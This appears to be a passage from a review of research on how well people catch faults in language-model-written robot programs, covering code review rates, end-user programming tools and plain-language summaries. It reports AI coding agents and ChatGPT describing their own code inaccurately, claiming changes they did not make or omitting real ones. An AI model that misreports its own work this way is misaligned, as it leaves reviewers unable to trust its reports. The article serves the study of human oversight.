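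Evidence from ordinary software also shows that such errors vary greatly between models. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 errors that stopped programs from compiling or made them crash. The programs were solutions to contest problems in four languages, none of them Python. The most common compilation error in C++ was a missing import, which Gemini 2.0 Flash made 532 times and the newer GPT-oss:120b made once.

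Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs often left out basic checks on their input, the ordinary-software equivalent of a missing step in a robot program. They excluded programs that ran normally but gave the wrong answer, because classifying those requires judging what the program was meant to do.

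## How many faults do people find when they read the code?

Readers can miss a fault that is visible in the code, as happened with Vemprala and colleagues' basketball program. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to give readers a mix of sound and faulty programs and record which ones they flag. No published experiment seems to have done this with generated robot programs.

Such an experiment would measure the hit rate, which is the share of faulty programs that the reader flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound programs that the reader flags. The hit rate alone means little, because a reader who flags every program has a hit rate of 100%.

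Two projects from 2026 come close to measuring how many faults people find by reading robot code. *RoboDx* (2026) planted faults in two programs that steer a simulated wheeled robot from point to point, but it gave the programs to AI agents rather than people to diagnose. Kim and colleagues tested their system with people and found that its automatic warnings led to better programs. That result doesn't show how many faults the users would have found by reading.

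The other evidence comes from robot code that people wrote and from ordinary software. In most of this evidence, programmers get about half of the cases right.

### Units in robot code

The study closest to robot programs, *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (Ore, Elbaum and colleagues, 2018), tested how well programmers identify units, which the drone program confused when it treated degrees as radians. The researchers took 20 snippets of C++ from open-source robot software, highlighted one variable in each, and asked 71 programmers to pick its unit from 21 options, including "no units". Without help, the programmers were right 51% of the time, and a correct answer took them 136 seconds on average. At that pace, a reviewer would need about 23 minutes for a program with ten such variables.

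The programmers also explained their choices. When they relied only on names, such as a variable called `torque`, they gave 36 right answers and 35 wrong ones. When they also worked through the arithmetic, they gave 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Some of that difference may come from the snippets, since not all of them had arithmetic. In another 23 answers, the programmer decided that the variable had no unit, and 19 of those were wrong. Radians were especially hard, with 10 of the 12 unaided answers wrong for the two snippets where the answer was radians.

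Some questions came with a suggested unit and a warning that it might be wrong. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 28%. Ore and colleagues chose the wrong suggestions at random, so many must have looked odd. A wrong comment in a generated program is usually plausible, like the drone program's "rotate 30 degrees at a time", so it could mislead more people. *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, a later and larger study of 97 developers, again found 51% accuracy. It also found that showing three suggestions at once kept the benefit of a correct suggestion without the harm of a wrong one.

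The programmers were naming units, not looking for faults, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers find faults. Their task was easier than a review because the question pointed to the variable that mattered, but harder because they saw only a snippet and three quarters of them had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems. More experienced programmers did no better, but only three had worked with robots for more than five years, too few to show whether experts would.

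Writing the unit beside every number helps only if people read the units. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they read TypeScript, a language in which programmers can label each variable with its type, such as text or number. The developers seldom looked at the labels, and were no better at finding bugs when the labels were there. Unit labels might still help, because "metres" is more informative than "number".

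A reader who does check units also has to know which mismatches are harmless. Canelas, Tabor and colleagues (*Is it a Bug?*) point out that robot programmers often mix units on purpose, for example in code for robots that steer by turning their two drive wheels at different speeds. A reader who flagged every mismatch would reject many correct programs.

### Programmers judging AI-written code

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions written by an older OpenAI model were correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition on a function's result and raises an error if the condition is false. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with one assertion. The programmers flagged 49% of the wrong assertions as wrong, along with 26% of the correct ones.

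Reviewers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. A manager therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals to trust. Neither years of programming nor skill in Python predicted who would do well.

The averages hide large differences between faults. One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion for it fails when the first list contains a shared number twice, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the fault. For another function, which deals with matching brackets, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but 82% also rejected the correct one, so the high rate is not evidence that programmers could tell the two apart.

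Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more developers to think aloud. The easier assertions were mostly those that developers could compare with the function's written description, one requirement at a time. One developer saw straight away that an assertion had left out a requirement about whole numbers. Someone reviewing a robot program can compare it with the user's request, but only for steps that the request mentions. A request for an omelette doesn't mention turning off the stove. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) found that non-programmers have the same trouble with omissions when they read descriptions of AI-written code.

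A robot program made of calls such as `pick_up` may be easier to follow than an assertion, which puts a lot of logic in one line. But Kaufman and Murali's programmers had everything they needed on the screen, and people reviewing robot programs often don't.

Code review in ordinary software gives similar figures. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed code that contained two planted security vulnerabilities, and 37% found one and 53% found the other. The researchers took these rates as a sign that the vulnerabilities were neither too easy nor too hard to find. Any such rate depends on which faults the researchers choose.

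Planted faults may also differ from the faults language models make. Software testers often make small artificial changes to a program and check whether their tests catch them. This works because tests that catch artificial faults tend to catch human programmers' mistakes too. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that this link did not hold for faults made by language models. The paper studied tests, not readers, but its finding is a reason to give more weight to Kaufman and Murali, who used wrong assertions that contained a model's own mistakes.

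### Beginners, with and without a warning

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 32 students who had taken one introductory course. They have much in common with an end user who knows a little Python. In each task, the students read a description of a function and the code a model had written for it, then predicted what the code would return for three inputs. They got all three predictions right in 32.5% of the tasks, and did worse when the code had a bug.

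Most of the 32 students assumed at some point that the code worked. 29 of them gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues had told them that the code might have bugs and that the point of the study was to find them. The same assumption would hide faults in a robot program. A reader who assumes that the robot is still holding the measuring cylinder won't notice that the gripper opened two lines earlier.

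The 32.5% probably understates how many bugs the students noticed, because half of them said they could sometimes tell that the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return. Many also struggled with compact Python such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. A robot library with plainly named functions would remove some of that difficulty.

Students do much better when something tells them that a fault exists. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a first programming course who used a model to write short C programs. Whenever the model wrote a correct program, the researchers' software tried to insert a small bug, such as a loop that starts one position too late, and showed the student the tests that now failed. When students encountered such a bug at the start of a task and edited the code by hand, they got it working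 92% of the time without asking the model again. The typical repair changed about four characters.

That 92% is a repair rate, since failed tests had already revealed the faults. The two groups of students had different tasks in different languages, so the gap between 32.5% and 92% doesn't measure how much a warning helps. It does suggest that noticing a fault is harder than repairing it, and someone who reads a robot program before its first run has no failed test to show that a fault exists.

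### Does looking longer help?

Kaufman and Murali's programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed. The extra time may be a result of noticing a fault, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers would catch more faults by slowing down. In the think-aloud sessions, developers who rejected an assertion had usually worked through an example that would break it, and most of them did so to confirm a suspicion they already had.

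An eye-tracking experiment also gives reason to doubt that more time means a closer check. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but each section was labelled as AI-generated for some participants and not for others.

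The label made people spend about 15 seconds longer on a 25-line section of code, an increase of 60%. But their eyes still moved across the code in jumps of the same length, and Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of more detailed reading. Several participants said in interviews that they had checked the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not support this.

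The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not count how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra seconds helped. The main lesson for robot programs is that a label such as "AI-generated, review carefully" may make people look at the code for longer without helping them find more faults.

The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check that the two matched. This would help someone reviewing a robot program to check the program against the prompt, but would help much less in judging whether the program is safe.

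### Code that runs and is still wrong

Missing a fault matters more when the faulty program runs without crashing. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) had three models write 450 Python scripts for construction safety, such as calculators for the load on a scaffold or the clearance needed below a worker in a harness. Of these, 384 ran without an error, but 174 of those (45.3%) got the safety calculation wrong.

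GPT-4o-Mini's scripts ran most often, but it also had the highest share of wrong calculations among the scripts that ran, at 56.3%. The fact that a script runs is therefore poor evidence that its numbers are right. Many of the errors would also look correct to a reader. One of Uddin's examples is a script that allows for twice the expected load on a scaffold, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that US rules require four times.

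The 45.3% figure shouldn't be applied to robots, because the models were small and are now old, and another model did most of the marking. Two software developers did check its judgements on 90 scripts and largely agreed. A wrong calculation can also err on the safe side. No one read the scripts to decide whether to use them, so the study doesn't measure how often readers catch faults.

Uddin also reports that most scripts contained invented data, such as the type of soil around a trench, but he had instructed the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing. The comparison between users is more informative, since the instructions were the same for all of them. The models invented data in 65% of scripts for requests in the style of a safety manager, who usually supplied the necessary figures, and in 87% for requests in the style of a construction worker, who left some out. Models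 could also invent heights and speeds that a robot user leaves out.

### What a hit rate means for the programs that pass

Suppose 5% of generated robot programs are dangerous, and a reviewer flags 60% of the dangerous programs and 20% of the safe ones. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of them for robot programs.

Out of 1,000 programs, 50 are dangerous and 950 are sound. The reviewer rejects 30 of the dangerous programs and 190 of the sound ones, and approves the rest. So 20 of the 780 approved programs (2.6%) are dangerous, and only 30 of the 220 rejected programs (14%) are.

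In general, if p is the share of programs that are dangerous, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the dangerous share of the approved programs is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The dangerous share of the rejected programs is

ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

The table gives the results for other readers and for a rarer fault. The second row uses the rates Kaufman and Murali measured for assertions.

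| Dangerous programs | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous share of approved | Dangerous share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 5% | 49% | 26% | 3.5% | 9% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 20% | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 10% | 0.06% | 4.3% |

When dangerous programs are rare, the first formula is close to p multiplied by (1 − h)/(1 − f). For the reviewer in the example, that factor is 0.4/0.8, so the review halves the danger whether 5% or 0.5% of programs are dangerous. With Kaufman and Murali's rates, review removes only about 30% of the danger. A reader whose hit rate equals their false alarm rate removes none of it, however many programs they reject.

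When faults are rarer, an approved program is more likely to be safe, but a larger share of rejections are false alarms. If 0.5% of programs are dangerous, the first reviewer rejects about 66 sound programs for every dangerous one. Someone has to spend time investigating each false alarm, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to approve programs more readily.

A second reader catches more dangerous programs, but the gain is limited because people tend to miss the same faults. If two reviewers each catch 60% of dangerous programs, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. They also reject 36% of the sound programs, and 1.3% of the programs they approve are still dangerous. But if only 10% of readers notice a certain fault, as with the assertion about repeated numbers, a second reader raises the chance of catching it only from 10% to 19%.

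### Faults that a test run doesn't reach

Even at these rates, reading can catch faults that a factory would miss if it only tried each program, because a test run shows only what happens under the conditions of that run. The apple loop with no time limit works when there is an apple for the camera to find and fails when there isn't. A test with an apple present would miss that fault, but a reader can find it by asking what ends the loop.

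The apple program that tries again after a slip is a similar case. If the apple slips in one attempt out of 200, ten test runs have a 95% chance of never reaching the second grasp. In that case, nobody sees where the arm goes when it tries again. Someone reading the code can see the second attempt as easily as the first.

A test can miss a fault even when it runs the faulty line. The drone program confuses degrees with radians, but this has no effect if the drone keeps a heading of 0 throughout the test, because 0 degrees and 0 radians are the same direction. A reader who checks the unit can find the mistake regardless of the heading.

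Testers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* found that such measures give little guidance in choosing tests that are good at finding faults in model-written code. Benchmarks can also miss faults. *RoboDx* includes only faults that its simulator can expose, so a high score doesn't show an ability to find faults that never appear in a simulated run.

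People can also read the code before anyone has built a virtual scene to test it in. Even a reader who notices only half of the loops that might never end halves a risk that a few successful test runs would leave in place.

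## What do end users do when they write and check robot programs with a language model?

In the experiments on reading code, researchers gave people a finished piece of code and asked them to judge it. An end user who types a request for a robot program can read the result, and can also try it on a virtual robot, change it or ask for another. Several research groups have watched people do this, and most of the participants had little or no experience with robots.

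These studies are good evidence of how users check programs, but weak evidence of how many faults they catch, because none of the researchers planted faults. Most of the studies measured whether people finished the task and how they felt about the software. A common measure is the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire of ten statements such as "I felt very confident using the system". It is scored out of 100, and a score above 68 is considered better than average. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a high score is no evidence of good checking.

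### Who opens the code?

Kim and colleagues write that novices often find generated robot code hard to verify. An earlier study, *Alchemist* (Karli, Chen and colleagues, 2024), suggests that many novices don't try to verify it. Five young researchers from biology, chemistry and biophysics and five graduate students in robotics tried a system built on GPT-4. Each participant used it to program a robot arm to pour from measuring cylinders into a beaker, as if preparing a medium for growing cell cultures. For safety, the robot poured beads instead of chemicals, and the containers were plastic instead of glass.

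The screen had a chat panel, a 3D view of the robot and its surroundings, and a terminal for running programs. The chat showed the model's explanation of each program but not the code, and users had to press a button to open the editor. Karli and colleagues hid the editor so that the code wouldn't overwhelm people. This is considerate towards beginners, but it also lets someone run a program on a real arm without looking at the code.

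Only one of the five life scientists used the editor, compared with four of the five roboticists. When something went wrong, the life scientists asked the model to fix it, while most of the roboticists changed the code themselves. One life scientist said they lacked the confidence to examine the code. Both groups averaged 1.8 errors per person, but the life scientists spent about 14 minutes debugging and the roboticists about 7.

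With only five people in a group, one participant can change the average a lot. One life scientist had five errors and gave the system a usability score of 12.5. Without that person, the life scientists' average usability score rises from 56 to about 67, close to the roboticists' 68.5. The same participant complained that the robot kept knocking things over. Karli and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to the robot's vision and motion planning, so reading the code would not have prevented them.

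The researchers counted errors from video and screen recordings, but they don't report how many the users noticed before the arm moved. They say some mistakes, such as an unnecessary action, become apparent only when the task goes wrong. A user who doesn't read code may first learn of a fault when a run fails.

### Flowcharts and blocks

Some designers show users a diagram of the program. In *Cocobo*, Ge, Dai and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people with limited programming experience to program a Temi, a wheeled service robot that can drive to a place, speak, ask a question and detect a person in front of it. In a chat, users described what the robot should do and confirmed a list of requirements. GPT-4 then produced the code, an explanation and a flowchart that users could edit. Participants could try a program on the robot at any time.

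All 16 participants finished their three tasks, and ten did so within the time allowed. The average usability score was 72.3. Twelve participants found the flowchart intuitive, and some used it to verify the program. Three found it difficult. One of those three couldn't tell what had changed after an update, and so couldn't review just the changes. The software could also explain any boxes the user selected, but only four participants used this feature.

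The flowchart can also look right when the code is wrong, because the model draws it from the code and may misdescribe a step. Its boxes describe what the robot does but don't show the actual parameters. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the different representations in depth.

One participant was pleased that the model added details they hadn't thought of. An extra line of dialogue is harmless on a robot that mostly talks, but an unrequested movement counted as a mistake in Fares and Herbold's factory programs.

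A system called ADMIRABLE avoids the problem of a misleading picture. Gargioni, in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Daniela Fogli at the University of Brescia, describes how it works:

1. The user describes a task in a chat, and the model turns the description into structured data.
2. Ordinary software converts the data into coloured blocks that fit together like puzzle pieces. The labels avoid jargon, so a condition reads "When-Do" instead of "If-Then".
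3. The user checks the blocks and can rearrange or replace them.
4. The user can watch a virtual copy of the robot carry out the task.
5. A fixed template turns the blocks into commands for the real robot.

The language model is used only in the first step. The blocks are therefore the program itself, at the level of "pick" and "place", rather than a separate description that could be wrong.

Gargioni tested the system with 12 people who had no background in computing or robotics, including a primary-school teacher and someone who worked in agriculture. They had about six minutes for each of five tasks with a small robot arm. Everyone completed all five tasks, except for one person who got 70% of the way through the first. The average usability score was 80.8.

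Participants struggled to build a condition from blocks without the chat. The one task that required this accounted for 22 of the 47 retries that Gargioni recorded. Loops also confused two people, who asked whether entering a 2 in the "Repeat" block would make the robot do the action twice or three times. Even with a friendly label, users can't check the number in a loop if they can't tell how often it will run.

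Conditions also make a simulated run harder to interpret. The virtual robot has no real sensors, so before each run the user ticks or clears a box to set whether the condition is true. Each run shows only one branch of the program. Checking one condition takes two runs, and checking every combination of three independent conditions takes eight. One participant assumed that the box made no difference, and a user who believes that could approve both branches after watching only one.

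The chat accepts at most two levels of nesting, such as a loop inside a condition. Gargioni explains in *Advancing End-User Development in Robotics with Large Language Models and Digital Twins* that people find deeper logic hard to put into words. The limit also gives reviewers fewer branches to check, but it doesn't apply to programs that users build directly from blocks.

Participants differed in how much checking they thought necessary. Two accepted the chat's suggestions without fully checking them, reasoning that "the system knows more than me". Four learned to treat the simulation as a step to complete before using the real robot. Another considered the simulation almost useless because the blocks already showed what would happen.

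### Pharmacists with nothing to find

Gargioni recruited nine people who worked in pharmacy or related research, six of them pharmacists, to try an earlier system, PRAISE, which was designed for their profession. They programmed a robot to help make up medicines for individual patients, specifying how it should mix the ingredients, which grid would hold the capsules and which container the capsules would go into. The study took place online, so no robot moved.

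After defining a preparation in the chat, each participant saw the program as a form and was instructed to check whether all the details were correct. The task suited the participants because a pharmacist can judge a mixing time or a choice of tool without knowing any robotics. For collisions, the design relies instead on objects in fixed positions and a robot that stops on its own if it hits something.

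The thesis argues that the form lets users discover and correct hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's output. But it also reports that careful prompting prevented hallucinations altogether in this study. If so, the participants had none to discover, and the study can't show whether they would have noticed one.

The chat was less consistent. It was supposed to end with a summary for the user to confirm, but sometimes the model gave the summary only after the user asked what to do next, so a check may be skipped if it depends on the model to start it.

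### Does it help to see the plan?

The studies described so far tested a single design, so they can't show which part of it helped. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the same system in a study of 35 adults. Users typed a request, and GPT-5.1 wrote a plan for two robot arms at a table. The plan was a list of actions with parameters, without loops or conditions. A high-level action such as `pick_and_place` contained about nine low-level ones, such as moving the arm or closing the gripper. Software corrected misplaced grasps and some likely collisions.

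Each participant's task was to set a table, pour two cups into a bowl as a snack, or clear a table into a box. They did it three times, each time with a different version of the system and up to ten minutes for planning. All three versions included a physics simulation, so a bowl released at the edge of the box might land inside or fall off. The versions differed in how much of the plan users could see and change.

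| Version | What users could see and change, besides the simulation | Average revisions | Average simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Nothing; they could only write a new request | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| High-level plan | The main actions, with the arm and object for each | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Full plan | Every action and position, which they could step through and edit | 6.9 | 7.6 |

Participants felt more in control with the full plan than with no plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale) and found the robot's behaviour more transparent (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Both differences were statistically significant but modest. Participants also rated the full plan higher than the high-level plan on task load, a measure of effort and strain (37.9 against 29.9).

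The high-level plan was not significantly better than no plan. Schroder and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to both see and edit the details. That may be right, but the full plan didn't score significantly better than the high-level plan on control or transparency. The high-level plan may have helped, but too little for a study of 35 people to detect.

Task success did not differ significantly between the versions. Participants got one point for each of three results, such as a cup standing within 10 centimetres of the bowl. This score is the only measure here that depends on whether the plan was right, and it doesn't cover safety. Schroder and colleagues did not measure how many faults people noticed.

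The full plan took significantly more effort only for clearing the table, the easiest task. One participant found the editing features unnecessary because the positions were already correct. Like this participant, reviewers will usually have many details to examine and nothing to fix if most generated programs are sound.

### Two cups at different heights

A plan in the paper's appendix shows how details can reveal a possible fault. One participant asked the robot to empty a cup into a bowl, put it back upright where it had been, and do the same with a second cup. In the plan, the gripper grips both cups at a height of 1.02 metres. It releases the second cup at 1.04 metres, about 2 centimetres higher, but releases the first at 1.10 metres. The first cup would therefore drop about 8 centimetres and may not stay upright.

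A reader doesn't need to know robotics to see that the plan treats the two cups differently, but has to compare two numbers that are many rows apart. Users of the high-level version could not have compared them, because it showed only the arm and the object. They would have had to notice the drop in the simulation. Schroder and colleagues print the plan as an ordinary example and don't comment on the heights.

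### Run it, watch it, ask again

In all three versions of SHRIMP, people ran slightly more than one simulation per revision, so they seem to have simulated nearly every new plan, whether or not they could read it. Having the full plan did not replace simulation, since people who had it revised their plans and ran the simulation more often.

Many users also checked their work in stages. Schroder and colleagues found three patterns in the requests, and many participants used more than one of them:

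- 21 people tested one part of the task at a time, then combined the parts in a final request.
- 10 people started with one part and made the request longer each time.
- 28 people described the whole task at once and then adjusted the wording.

Testing one part at a time is sensible because a failure is easier to trace when little has changed. One participant had the robot move a cup into the box, then the other cup, then the bowl, and finally asked for all three together. For this last request, the model wrote a new plan, which didn't have to contain the actions the participant had already watched. The earlier tests gave some reason for confidence in the new plan, but it still needed to be checked.

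Six participants noticed that similar requests could produce different plans. Sometimes a request failed even though a similar one had worked before, because the model had ordered the actions differently and left the arm in a position from which it couldn't reach its target. Participants didn't know this was the cause, and one was still puzzled at the end about why the same prompts had succeeded in the first trial and failed in the other two. Users can therefore infer little about the next plan from having approved one, even if they type exactly the same words.

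Like the life scientists who used Alchemist, many people preferred to ask for changes rather than edit the program themselves. Some who had trouble placing an object kept rewording their request when changing a number would have been quicker. One person who had access to the full plan still asked in words for the cup and spoon to move 12 inches. But "next to the bowl" doesn't obviously correspond to any position parameter, so a user has to know which number to change.

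In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) studied 12 beginners aged 23 to 67 who programmed a care robot in a simulated scene to rearrange objects on a table, prepare a meal and feed a virtual person. The screen listed and explained the functions each program had used, but only after the program had run, so participants had to check mainly by watching.

Each of the 12 participants used two versions of the system. In the first, a model wrote the program and the robot ran it. In the second, another model reviewed each program before the robot ran it, and the system saved useful sequences of actions for later. Participants needed an average of 5.8 requests to rearrange the objects with the first version and 1.9 with the second. Half of them succeeded with the first version, and 11 succeeded with the second.

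For feeding, by contrast, eight people succeeded with the reviewed programs and nine with the unreviewed ones. Woods and Seifi explain that feeding often needed small corrections near the end, so a quick response was more useful than careful planning. Watching the robot miss and then nudging it is reasonable in a simulation, but with a real person in the chair, the user would be making those corrections with a fork already close to someone's face.

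### Do users notice when the program is wrong?

In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025) asked ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, to extend a robot's plan from wiping part of a tray to wiping all of it. Software had derived the original plan from a video of someone wiping that part. The users read the plan as a diagram with written descriptions, asked a model aloud for changes, and rated each new version before the robot moved. Someone other than the users also judged the plans.

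The participants made 24 requests and were satisfied with the results of 17, partly satisfied with 4 and dissatisfied with 3. They noticed when the model had left out some of the changes they wanted or added others they hadn't asked for. An experimenter who rated the same results agreed with the participants in most cases. In one of the exceptions, the new plan did what the user had asked, but the user was only partly satisfied. Merlo and colleagues think this was because the request had left out two points on the tray. If so, the user was checking the plan against the goal and not just the request.

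This result is encouraging, but the plans were short and the study relied on the experimenter's opinion rather than a list of known faults. Participants also judged whether each plan matched their request, not whether it was safe.

The wording of the diagram affects which faults a reader can find. Software translates each target position into words such as "above", "touching" or "below". In a separate trial by a researcher, errors in the video tracking placed the sponge "below" the tray at some points, and the robot pressed down with more than 60 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 6 kilograms. An untrained reader can see that a sponge shouldn't be below the tray it is wiping. But "touching" covers any height within a centimetre, and the software rounds rotations to the nearest 45 degrees, so smaller errors don't show in the text.

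None of these studies tested factory workers, and PRAISE is the only one that tested the health-sector staff its system was meant for. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026), care providers taught a robot over several visits without live feedback from a robotics expert. They taught it by demonstrating tasks, so they had no generated program to inspect.

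Researchers could measure hit rates and false alarm rates with only a small change to the existing experiments. With ADMIRABLE, for example, they could secretly swap the two branches of a condition in some programs, so that the robot puts failed samples where the good ones belong.

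## Can a non-programmer check a plain-language summary instead?

Someone who can't read Python can still find some faults in a program by reading a description of what it does, but only if the description includes the faulty step. Even then they often miss the fault, as Virk and Liu found when they gave non-programmers accurate descriptions of AI-written code. The wording of the description makes a large difference, and the apple loop is a short example that shows why.

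### Two summaries of the apple loop

The loop moves a robot sideways until its camera detects an apple. A vague summary might be:

> The robot moves right until it finds the apple.

A more exact summary might be:

> The robot checks its camera for an apple. If it detects none, it moves right at 10 centimetres a second and checks again. It repeats this until it detects an apple. The program sets no limit on time or distance and sends no stop command at the end.

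The vague summary is accurate, but it nearly repeats the user's instruction, "move rightwards until you see the apple". A reader who compares the two will find that they match and will probably picture the robot finding an apple. The exact summary includes the words "if it detects none", which remind the reader that the robot might not find one. The reader can then ask what happens if there is no apple at all, and learn from the last sentence that the robot keeps going.

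The exact summary can't be written from the code alone, because the speed in centimetres and the direction "right" depend on the library's documentation. Its last sentence also describes things the program doesn't do, and no summary can list all of those. A designer could instead require every summary to answer a few fixed questions: what ends each repetition, what happens if the robot can't find an object, and what is still moving, switched on or in the gripper when the program ends. An answer to the last question would have revealed that the omelette program left the stove on. No published study seems to have tested such a list on robot programs.

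An exact summary also gets longer as the program does. A program with seven library calls needs only a few sentences, but a hundred-line program could need pages, and a shorter summary has to drop details. "Puts both cups back" would be a true summary of the two-cup plan that Schroder and colleagues print, but it would leave out that the robot lets go of one cup about 8 centimetres too high.

The order of the steps matters too. In a user study in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and tried to work out its goal as they read more of its plan. People who read the steps in the order the robot would carry them out needed almost the whole plan to do as well as those who read the most informative steps first. People who started with the last step needed half the plan. Recognising a goal is different from finding a fault, but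 the result is a reason to put the final state, such as a stove that is still on, near the top of a summary.

### When the model describes its own program

The simplest method is to ask the model that wrote the program to explain it, as Ge and colleagues do in Cocobo. But this model has seen the user's request, so it may describe what the user wanted instead of what the code does.

A language model can also describe its own code incorrectly. Below the ball-catching program that Vemprala and colleagues print, ChatGPT describes the robot's speed within two sentences as constant, as proportional to the distance from the ball, and as increasing when the robot gets closer. Only the second description matches the code, which multiplies the distance by 0.5. If both positions were in metres, the robot would move at 2 metres a second when it was 4 metres from the ball and slow to 0.5 metres a second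 at 1 metre. Someone who believed the third description would expect a slow start and might stand next to the robot when it moves fastest.

A non-programmer could notice that a speed can't be constant and also increase. But even the correct part of the explanation doesn't make the program's worst fault clear. The ball's location is in pixels, but the explanation refers to the difference between "the ball's and robot's locations", which sounds like two places on the court and wouldn't prompt a reader to ask about units.

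Better figures on how accurately coding agents describe their own code come from ordinary software. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 sets of code changes that agents submitted with their own descriptions. By an automatic score, 1.7% of the descriptions matched the code badly, ranging from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. The true share is probably higher, because the score caught only 55% of the mismatches in a sample that two researchers labelled by hand. The score also relies on rough signs, such as whether a long change has a very short description, so it would miss a description that gave the wrong speed or reversed a direction.

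Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. In 45% of them, the main problem was that the description included changes the agent hadn't made, and in 22% it was that the description left out significant changes. An invented change could be especially dangerous in a robot program. If a summary includes "slows down near people" and the code doesn't do this, the user may stand closer to the robot than they would have with no summary.

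### When another model describes the program

A second model that writes the summary from the code alone can't copy the user's request. If the user asked for the white box and the program names the blue one, the model should write "blue", and the user can spot the difference. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) tested a similar arrangement, in which a model summarised faulty code without seeing the original task and then used the summary to repair the code. The paper calls such summaries "useful but limited", and they helped less when the fault came from a misunderstanding of the task.

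Names, comments and messages in code hint at its purpose, and *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) shows how these hints can mislead a model. The researchers made small changes to programs and had GPT-4 summarise the results. Some summaries were so general that they fitted both the original and the changed program, while others described the original instead of the changed one. One altered program multiplied two numbers that such programs normally divide, and GPT-4 still wrote "divided by". In another, fixed text in the code led GPT-4 to misdescribe what the program printed.

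The omelette program ends by printing "Enjoy your omelette!", so a model could easily report that the robot cooks an omelette. Removing comments and messages before the second model reads the code might help. *When Names Disappear* (2025) goes further and replaces the names in programs with meaningless ones. In two examples from programming contests, the summaries stayed correct. With another set of programs, the model tended to describe the code line by line instead. That is a poor summary for someone who wants the gist, but it could suit a reviewer. A robot program has to keep some of its names, though, because without the name `pick_up` the model can't tell what the call does.

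Models have become much better at reading code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) cites a study of earlier models in which 67% of line-by-line explanations were correct, and another in which a third of the explanations of faulty code left out at least one logic error. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), the weakest model answered 95% of the questions about robot software correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered all of them correctly. However, the questions were about the software's structure, such as which parts communicate with each other, so a model could answer them all and still overlook a loop with no time limit.

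### When fixed rules translate the program

Ordinary software can also translate code into English, without a language model. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built such a system for spreadsheets and called the method grounded abstraction matching. It works like this:

1. The user types a request, and a language model turns it into Python, which the user never sees.
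2. Software analyses the Python and works out what each part is, such as a column, a number or a piece of text.
3. The software matches each operation to a sentence template and shows the results as a list of steps.
4. The user can edit the steps and send them back to the model as a new request.

In the paper's example, a journalist wants the average length of each astronaut's missions. The program divides the astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in their list of missions, so it ignores every other kind of flight. The journalist sees some empty cells, reads the step that contains "count 'STS'", and replaces it with a rule that counts the commas in the list and adds one.

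The step is more informative than the spreadsheet here. One astronaut in the example spent 3,307 hours in space over one Shuttle flight and one Soyuz flight. The faulty program would give an average of 3,307 hours per flight instead of 1,653.5, and the wrong number looks plausible.

Summaries made with fixed rules don't contain invented steps or guesses about a program's purpose. But a mistake in a template appears every time a program uses that function, and a template can only include what its writer knew. "Move to the box" doesn't tell the reader whether the arm goes around obstacles unless someone checked and added that to the template. Numbers copied straight from the code can also mislead readers. Python counts from zero, so its position 1 is the second item in a list, and the spreadsheet system had to add one before showing the number to users.

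A robot library with a few dozen functions would suit this method well. Its developers could write one careful sentence per function, stating the units and stopping conditions, and reuse it in every summary. Gargioni's coloured blocks use much the same idea.

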